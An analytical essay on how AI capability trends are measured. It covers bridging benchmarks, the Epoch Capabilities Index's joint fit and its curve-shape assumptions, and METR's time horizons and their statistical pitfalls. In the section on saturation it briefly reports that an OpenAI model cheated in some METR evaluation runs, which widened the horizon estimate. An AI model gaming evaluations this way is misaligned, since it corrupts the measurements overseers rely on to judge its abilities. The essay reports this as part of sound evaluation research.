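A successor to Tier 4 already exists. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The test therefore starts at its floor by design. Any model that does well on it will probably score close to 100% on Tier 4, so the two tests may have few informative bridge models.

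### METR's change of task suite

The best-documented real join comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with a revised one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had results on the old suite, and its comparison gives both values for seven of them:

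| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The weakest models' time horizons fell on the new suite and the others' rose, which widened the range. METR also changed the software that runs the tasks, but that explains little of the difference. When it ran three models on the new tasks under both systems, each model's horizons were almost the same. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

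Costa measured the stretch in his August 2026 audit by fitting the formula from section 2 to the logarithms of the seven pairs. A slope of 1 would mean the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. By this fit, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old suite, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Leaving out each model in turn gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model produces the result.

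A fit to January's table gives a steeper slope, about 1.26. The difference probably comes from a modelling mistake that tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR (2026) fixed it in March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR adds that its results become more sensitive to modelling choices as the suite saturates. Keeping a test too long therefore makes the horizons less reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model closest to saturating the suite, reasonable alternative curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of curve generally mattered less for other models.

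METR's headline doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. The stretch accounts for most of the change, since a slope of 1.206 alone would reduce 165 days to 137, although the two sets of models differ slightly.

The doubling time over the full period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is not good evidence that the change of suite did not affect the long trend. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and kept their old values in the stitched series. If Costa's line held for them too, the doubling time would be about 162 days. It may not hold for such weak models, because none of the 73 new tasks came from METR's set of very short tasks, which presumably matter most for them.

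### What seven models can detect

Costa's power calculation estimates the smallest stretch that such a bridge could reliably reveal. It starts from the standard error of the slope, which is about 0.072 for the METR bridge. With seven models, an estimated slope must differ from 1 by at least 2.57 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of getting such an estimate, the true slope must differ from 1 by about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25.

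The MMLU and MMLU-Pro comparison in section 2 has almost the same limit. A 10 or 15% change in slope can therefore go undetected in both bridges, and that is enough to make steady progress look noticeably faster or slower after a join. With the same noise and spread of scores, detecting a 10% change as reliably would take about 31 models in common for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair.

If the true slope between METR's suites is 1.206, a fit to seven models had only a 63% chance of detecting that it differs from 1. An estimate below about 1.18 would not have been significant, so bridges of this size tend to exaggerate the departures they detect. Noise in the old horizons, which Costa's fit again ignores, probably lowers the estimate.

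Adding the seven other models that METR re-estimated would reduce the detectable departure from 0.25 to about 0.16, if their noise and spread were similar. Doubling the spread of log horizons would cut the number of models needed to detect a 10% departure from 31 to about ten. For this reason, Costa recommends choosing common models across the whole previous score range.

### How selection tilts the line

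Designers make new tests hard for current models. *AutoBencher* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists difficulty for existing models as one of three goals for a benchmark, along with importance and novelty. This does not by itself bias a joint fit, provided there are enough bridge models to estimate the test's difficulty, but selecting questions because current models failed them does. The data vendor AfterQuery reports that a question entered Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, only if frontier models at the time failed it.

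Suppose designers write 1,000 questions. A model always fails 800 of them and answers each of the other 200 correctly half the time. If the designers keep only the questions it fails, about 900 remain, and its score on them is zero. On a second run it would get about 50 right, or 5.6%, without having improved. The filter therefore makes the first gains after launch look too large. An analyst who uses the filtering run to estimate the test's difficulty will overestimate it, and will then overestimate the ability of every later model too. Running the same models again on the finished test and discarding the first result fixes this.

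Evaluators seldom retest old models. METR left some out of its new suite because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed large changes to their software, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may also skip some new releases for lack of capacity. If the only models run on both suites are recent and similar, the slope relating new scores to old ones is uncertain, which could tilt the trend line either way. If the old points stay on the old scale, the direction of the error depends on the slope. A slope above 1, as in METR's case, probably makes weak early models look too strong and long-run growth look too slow.

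Choosing record-holders as bridge models biases the level upward. If five models each have a true success rate of 88% on a 100-question test, the best of them will score about 92% on average. Matching the new test to that score raises the rest of the line by about two and a half months of progress in the running example.

Maintainers also favour tests that still have headroom, which has two opposite effects when skills improve at different speeds. Suppose one skill improves by 2 units a year and another not at all, and each has a new test just beyond the frontier. Only the first skill's test scores ever rise above the floor, so only that test meets an entry rule based on scores, and the trend line rises by 2 units a year instead of the average of 1. The exit rule has the opposite effect, because tests of fast-improving skills reach their ceilings first, and after they leave, the slower skills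 determine the trend. Without separate results for each skill, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

Developers also add an upward bias. Krakauer notes that they optimise their models against known benchmarks, and they have had more time to do this for an old test than for a new one. If this training raises a bridge model's score on test A from 88 to 93% but leaves its test B score unchanged, matching the levels in logits adds about three and a half months of false progress to every later point.

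## Fitting many tests to one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A model with scores on six tests links all six, but joining tests two at a time uses only some of those links. The joint fit described in section 5 uses all of them. Ho and colleagues produced such a fit in their Rosetta Stone paper, and Epoch AI now maintains an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### 1,324 scores and 253 unknowns

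Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if all 179 models in the paper had been tested on all 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. The other results came from outside sources, which often used different prompts or software. If a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the tests.

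The fit estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, for a total of 255 unknowns. Fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark leaves 253. A standard least-squares program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to shrink the sum of the squared gaps between the actual scores and the predicted scores, σ(a(C − D)). The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force ability to rise over time.

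The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark score equal weight, however long the test. A model's MMLU result, which averages about 16,000 questions, counts as much as its result on a test of a hundred questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore roughly double its influence without adding any data.

### Why the zero and the unit are free choices

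Suppose someone adds the same number δ to every ability and every difficulty. The predicted scores depend only on

a((C + δ) − (D + δ)) = a(C − D)

so none of them changes. Now suppose someone divides every ability and difficulty by k and multiplies every slope by k:

ka(C/k − D/k) = a(C − D)

Different abilities, difficulties and slopes can produce the same scores. In the running example, the year 2 model has ability 2 and test B has difficulty 4 and slope 2, which gives −4 logits and a score of 1.8%. An ability of 20, a difficulty of 40 and a slope of 0.2 give the same score, as do an ability of 102, a difficulty of 104 and a slope of 2. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by a negative number and dividing every slope by that number also leaves the scores unchanged, but it puts the best models at the bottom of the scale and makes every slope negative.

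These versions fit any data equally well, so the analyst has to choose one. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, the common-sense test from section 1, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an ability of 2.65. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

Percentage differences between scores depend on where the scale's zero is set, so a 66% higher score doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66% more able than GPT-4. Comparisons between gaps are safer, because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change their ratio. For example, the step from GPT-4o to o1 is about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

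Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale with two models instead of a benchmark, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 to 16 ECI points a year.

### Which scores determine a model's ability

The S-curve determines how much each score affects the fit. In a least-squares fit, a score's influence on the ability estimate grows with the square of the sensitivity from section 1, a · p(1 − p). On the same test, a score of 50% therefore counts about 160 times as much as a score of 98%.

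In the running example, a model with an ability of 2.5 scores 95% on test A, 50% on the middle test from section 5 (difficulty 2.5) and 5% on test B. If the difficulties and slopes are already known, a 4-point error on the middle test moves the model's estimated ability by 0.075 units, or nearly a month of progress. The same error on test A moves it by 0.014 units, or about five days.

The weighting favours mid-range scores too much, because scores near the limits are also less noisy. Under the ECI's noise assumption (section 4), the ratio of the weight at 50% to the weight at 98% falls from about 160 to 13.

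Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, with an ECI of 142, a score of 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. One score is above the midpoint and the other below, which places the model's ability between the difficulty levels of the two tests. Both scores are also well away from the limits. A model that scored 99% and 1% would still fall between the two tests, but its position would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve's tails.

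### What the penalty does to distances

Least squares alone can produce implausibly steep slopes for tests with few scores, so Ho and colleagues add L2 regularization, a penalty on the squares of the fitted numbers, with a strength of 0.1. The penalty pulls slopes toward zero. The estimated ability gap between two models is the difference between their logit scores, divided by the slope, so a slope that is too shallow overstates the gap.

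In a simplified case, a test has a true slope of 2, and the analyst already knows the abilities of the models that took it. Half the models are 0.5 units above the test's difficulty and score 73%, and half are 0.5 units below it and score 27%. The analyst chooses the slope a that minimises the sum of the squared errors plus 0.1 · a².

| Models with scores on the test | Fitted slope | Apparent gap between two new models scoring 27% and 73% |
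|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.63 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.80 |

With more scores, the errors outweigh the penalty and the slope stays closer to its true value. The size of the effect depends on how the program scales the penalty against the errors, so only the direction applies to the real fit, where other tests also constrain the abilities.

Shrinking every slope by the same factor would be harmless, because it would only stretch the scale. But the newest tests have the fewest scores on the steep part of their curves, so their slopes have the least data to offset the penalty and could shrink the most. The distances between the newest models could then grow relative to those between older ones, making a steady climb appear to speed up. A penalty that also covers abilities has the opposite effect, because it pulls the models furthest from zero back toward the rest. It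 is hard to tell which effect is larger without refitting the data at several penalty strengths. Lewis reports that switching the penalty off widens the difference in slope between newer and older benchmarks, which is relevant to the dispute in section 9.

### Testing the curve and the choice of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to compare the clipped line with the logistic curve (R² 0.868 and 0.864, as in section 1). They held out a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The line and the curve did about equally well, with mean squared errors that correspond to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

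In the paper, the logistic has the better AIC, by about 18, but a slightly lower R². Both fits have 253 parameters, so the two measures would agree if they were calculated from the same errors. Presumably the R² is for the hidden scores and the AIC is for the fit on all the data. Either way, the difference between the links is tiny compared with the typical error of 10 points.

The researchers also refitted the scale 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks, and measured the yearly gain in each fit. The median gain was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so no single benchmark is responsible for the upward trend.

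However, random removal can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and a random subset would lean the same way. The test also measures only the average gain, so the line could bend differently from one subset to another while its average slope stayed near 0.54.

The choice of period affects the estimated yearly gain more than the random removal of benchmarks does. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onward. Adding about 100 earlier results lowered the yearly gain to 0.42 units, just below the lowest estimate from random removal. On this longer series, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1, though many users thought the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues warn that the early estimates rest on sparse data, so the links between benchmarks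 are also weakest in that period.

Replacing WinoGrande with another anchor benchmark changed the estimates only slightly. In a fit without a penalty, the choice of anchor could change only the scale's zero point and unit. Including models with fewer scores left the trend similar but produced more outliers.

To check whether developers train their models for particular tests, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks from 2024 onward into those on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score and those on which none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. But with only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily miss a real effect of this size.

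All of these checks assume that a single number describes each model. This assumption works fairly well on average, with a mean R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test from section 4, and worse on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. Adding more tests of the same kinds would not remove this pattern, and would raise or lower the index scores of particular developers' models depending on which kind of test dominated.

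### Whether every test shares one curve

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that changes in the slope of the trend show faster or slower progress. Both claims hold only if equal distances on the scale mean equal gains in ability, which a correct ranking of models does not guarantee.

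Lewis objects that the distances are valid only if all the benchmarks share one curve shape (section 2). On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. The fit assumes this for every benchmark, whether it tests science or coding.

The running example shows what happens without the assumption. The third column of this table replaces each ability with its square.

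| Year | Ability | Ability squared | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% | under 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | under 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | over 99% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | over 99% | 88% |

The models' scores and order are the same on both scales. On the first scale the frontier gains 1 unit every year, while on the second its yearly gain rises from 1 to 9. If each test can have its own curve, either scale can fit the scores perfectly.

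Only the assumption that the tests' curves share the same shape rules out the second scale. On the first scale, scores on both tests rise from 12% to 50% over one unit and from 50% to 88% over the next. On the second, those rises take 1 and 3 units for test A but 7 and 9 for test B, so no shifting or stretching turns one curve into the other. If the curves may differ in shape, any renumbering of the scale that keeps the models in order fits the data equally well, so the scores establish only the order.

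Lewis sees no reason why such different kinds of test should relate to general ability in the same way, as the assumption requires. He also finds that some of the benchmark curves on Epoch AI's website look more S-shaped than others, and that the data are too sparse and noisy to distinguish the logistic from similar curves. In its favour, the assumption is simple and predicts scores about as well as the one alternative that Ho and colleagues tried. But good predictions of scores don't establish the distances, as the table shows.

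The best reply to Lewis is that the broad rise does not depend on the exact curve, and he largely accepts this (section 2). Replying to a reader in the comments under the essay, he compared the scale to many rulers laid end to end, which measure a long distance roughly correctly even if the marks on each are badly placed. He guessed that the apparent acceleration would also remain under a different link function.

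He kept his main objection, though. Refitting with a clipped line changes the curve but still uses the same one for every benchmark, so it does not test whether the benchmarks share a shape. As further support for the broad rise, Lewis notes that models' ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, which don't record the distances between models. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the abilities and their squares in the table above have a correlation of 0.96, even though one series rises at a steady rate and the other speeds up ninefold.

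Changing the link function might also matter more than Lewis concedes. Both curves that Ho and colleagues tried are symmetric, so raising a score from 12 to 50% takes as much extra ability as raising it from 50 to 88%. Suppose instead that every test has the same slightly lopsided curve, on which the second increase takes 10% more ability than the first. In a chain of tests like test A, each one unit harder than the last, the second increase on one test covers the same range of ability as the first increase on the next, so each range is 10% longer than the one before. A frontier that seemed to gain one unit every year would actually gain 2.4 times as much ability in the tenth year as in the first.

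A lopsidedness of 10% would be nearly invisible in data where predictions typically miss by 10 points. It is also plausible, because the lopsided Gompertz curve had the lowest AIC on one of Krakauer's five benchmarks in section 1. If the tests were lopsided in different directions, most of the effect would cancel out. The effect would also bend the line gradually, so it could not by itself explain a sudden change of pace in a particular year.

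In the same comment, Lewis suggested using simulations to find out how much the curves would have to differ to produce a large false acceleration or slowdown. If slight differences were enough, the ECI's distances would deserve little trust, but his objection would matter much less in practice if it took distortions far larger than any in the real curves. The chain above suggests that small distortions are enough when they all run in the same direction, so it is important to find out whether they do.

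### The index in November 2026

According to Epoch AI, the ECI now combines 41 benchmarks, more than it did in the paper, and its code is public. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, holds the latest record of 174. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A chart by Globaia puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 122 on the same version of the scale.

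According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is above the trend, but that its score is just one data point.

Individual steps along the frontier are uncertain. In the same Epoch AI data, from before the latest change of method, o1 scores 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The next record-holder, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the second model may not have been better. The rise of about 50 points since GPT-4 is much larger than intervals of this size.

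In November 2026, Epoch AI also changed how it fits the index, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. The starting ranges do a similar job to the older method's L2 penalty, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that values near zero are more likely.

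The new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The error bars in the original paper showed only how far a model's ability could move before the total error rose by 5%, which is not a probability. Bogaart and colleagues can now estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities still assume that the curve is right, so they do not account for Lewis's objection.

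Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's score can change after its release even if nobody tests it again. The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Still, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score before the refit as 166, 3 points below the November value. Comparing that older figure with Fable 5.2's 174 would give a gap of 8 points instead of 5. All the points on an ECI chart, including those for old models, should therefore come from one fit.

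Lee also breaks the index down by subject. On mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scored 170, a record at the time. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A frontier series for software would have left out Astra, although Astra held the overall record.

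## Using task length as the scale: METR's time horizons

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, and the distances between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark shares one curve. METR (section 5 covers its change of task suite) instead sets each task's difficulty by measuring how long skilled people need to do it, without using any AI results. It can then express a model's ability in minutes or hours.

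### Reading a horizon off a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. For each model, they fit the curve

P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the logistic formula from section 1, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Solving for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

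t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/a)

and so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/a), if the logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8. Its curve then looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% |

The 80% horizon is 21 minutes, nearly six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six for real models.

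The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

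Each model has its own slope in this formula, whereas in the ECI each test does. Two models' curves can therefore cross, so that one has the longer 50% horizon and the other the longer 80% horizon. METR also fits each model separately, so a new release can't change older models' horizons, unlike in the ECI, where it can change their scores.

### Three task sets end to end

The tasks come from three sets:

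| Task set | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Human time | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Picking the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Writing fast code for a graphics chip |

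METR at first had only HCAST and RE-Bench, on which models from before 2023 score zero. It wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the line back to GPT-2 in 2019. The success rates that Kwa and colleagues report for each set show how the line passes from one to the next:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
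| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% |

METR's series is still stitched together from different task sets. GPT-3.5 falls where two of them meet, scoring 95% on one and 1% on the other, much like the models between tests A and B in the running example. METR uses human completion times instead of bridge models to measure the distance between the two sets.

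Human completion times can only serve as a common scale if they measure the same thing in each task set, and METR timed the sets differently. For SWAA, METR employees used a web app that excluded time spent reading general instructions. For HCAST, contractors worked in the same environment as the AI models. METR reviewed recordings of 50 HCAST attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task is overhead, the task contains only five minutes of work but sits one doubling higher on the scale. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours because people had eight hours to get the best result they could.

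There are also few tasks between 30 seconds and four minutes, and success rates drop abruptly across that gap. (Section 9 asks whether the change from SWAA to HCAST contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.)

### How failing an easy task can lengthen the horizon

The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on tasks of one length affect the estimate at every other length. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most likely. This rule penalizes a failure ten times as heavily where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 50%. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, so the fit flattens the curve, which reduces the penalty by lowering the predicted success rate on short tasks.

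Suppose the results on medium-length tasks hold a model's estimated success rate at two thirds for four-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.9, its 50% horizon is 8.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 1.9 hours. If a few failures on one-minute tasks flatten the slope to 0.6, the 80% horizon shrinks to 1.3 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline number, grows to 12.7 hours even though the model has done worse.

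In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR showed the same effect with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Failures on very long tasks would constrain the long-task end of the curve, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

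The regularization error from section 5 also distorted horizons by changing the slope. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's software had included a penalty on the square of the slope, similar to the one in the ECI, which made every curve too flat. Flattening a curve moves the 50% point toward longer tasks for a strong model, which passes most of the suite, and toward shorter tasks for a weak model, which fails most of it. The error also lowered 80% horizons for nearly all models.

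METR then tried other curves. One gave all models the same slope, and another capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips. Others used an S-curve with much thicker tails, or smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR left whole families of similar tasks out of the fit and predicted their results, the curve with a shared slope predicted best, so fitting a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

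The curve is only one of the choices that matter. These are the effects on Claude Opus 4.6, with approximate figures calculated from the percentage changes in METR's note:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit after the correction | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
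| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The noise adjustment is needed because human times vary. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Because the noise can't be removed directly, METR added more, measured the effect and extrapolated backwards. It could not rule out a true reduction in the horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

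The estimate drops on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on four of those tasks between 0 and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on the same four between 86 and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are probably genuine. Even so, these few tasks moved the estimate by nearly five hours.

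METR's alternative analyses for Opus 4.6 all produced estimates inside the published confidence interval, which is very wide. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

### One record drawn as a line or an exponential

The steep rise in time horizons comes largely from converting the score to hours. Imagine a suite whose tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours. That range covers 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of task length contains 6% of the tasks. If a model passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails the rest, each doubling of its horizon adds 6 points to its score:

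| Score on the whole suite | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| 56% | 11 minutes |
| 62% | 22 minutes |
| 68% | 44 minutes |
| 74% | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours |

If these were six successive years, the scores would plot as a straight line and the horizons as an exponential curve. Real models fail some short tasks and pass some long ones, but because the logistic curve is symmetric, these failures and successes roughly cancel out in the middle of the range.

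METR's suite is less even than this, but the step size is about the same. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critique by shash42, a reader gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, the horizon tripled from 94 minutes for o3 to 289 for Opus 4.5, so the score rose about 5.6 points for each doubling of the horizon. The commenter notes that a sceptic could see the same year as ten points of progress for a great deal of money.

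shash42 reconstructed the exponential trend from the models' overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, without knowing which tasks each model had passed, and suspected that the logistic assumption produced it. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give the same trend. In his account, the exponential appears because the task lengths are roughly evenly spread on a log scale and raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate.

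The reply is right about the curve, and the example above doesn't need a logistic. But that doesn't make the exponential a property of the models alone. METR chose the spread of tasks, and with a different spread the raw scores would have followed a different path. The horizons would have changed much less, because a task's human time doesn't depend on the other tasks in the suite. This is the main advantage of an external scale over a raw score. However, the scale can't establish whether a doubling of human time is always the same step in ability.

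### The suite runs out

A model that scores 88% on the evenly spread suite has only two doublings left, however able it is. METR's real suite has the same problem. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", which is a lower bound, like the perfect scores in section 2.

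Only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. If a model has an even chance of passing each of those five, its success rate on them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, an error of that size changes the horizon by a factor of four to five. Estimates were already imprecise before the frontier reached this point. The original 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

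METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the OpenAI model cheated. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the gap is about 20 months of progress. The upper figure is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the curve's assumed shape beyond the data.

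Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart ended with Mythos in May. METR's page lists several later or comparable models without time horizons, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The original suite also had few tasks between one and four hours long, the range that frontier models' time horizons crossed in 2025. shash42 counted only 14. HCAST's documentation describes the tasks' topics, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work, so a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, which developers have commercial reasons to do anyway.

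### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR defends the unit mainly as a way to measure growth over a wide range. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stood by the slope of the long-run trend. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, with the error shrinking steadily to zero for the shortest tasks, the doubling time would change by only about 8%.

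That argument is strong for the whole period but weaker for a single year. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In the full version 1.1 suite, 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate because they lack valid human times.

Human time also has the advantage of applying to very different tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a common currency and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. In the original data, the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. When a reader removed the SWAA tasks, this fell to 51%. One of the METR paper's authors answered that any narrower range of lengths would lower the figure.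 He is right, but this means that much of the 83% comes from the contrast between tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many minutes, so it is weaker evidence about the difference between a two-hour task and an eight-hour one.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the unit more directly. They modeled the relationship between AI difficulty and log human time as a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. Their model predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures, and most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

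Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability on its suite, even if the labels in minutes are misleading for part of the axis.

The labels also depend on whose time METR measures. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the staff's times would predict. METR therefore interprets a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Timing a different group would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope if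 the ratio between the groups' times were constant, but would bend the line if the ratio varied with task length.

In other fields, the relation between task length and success can shift or disappear. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require vision than for software tasks. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs whose prices should roughly track the hours involved. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

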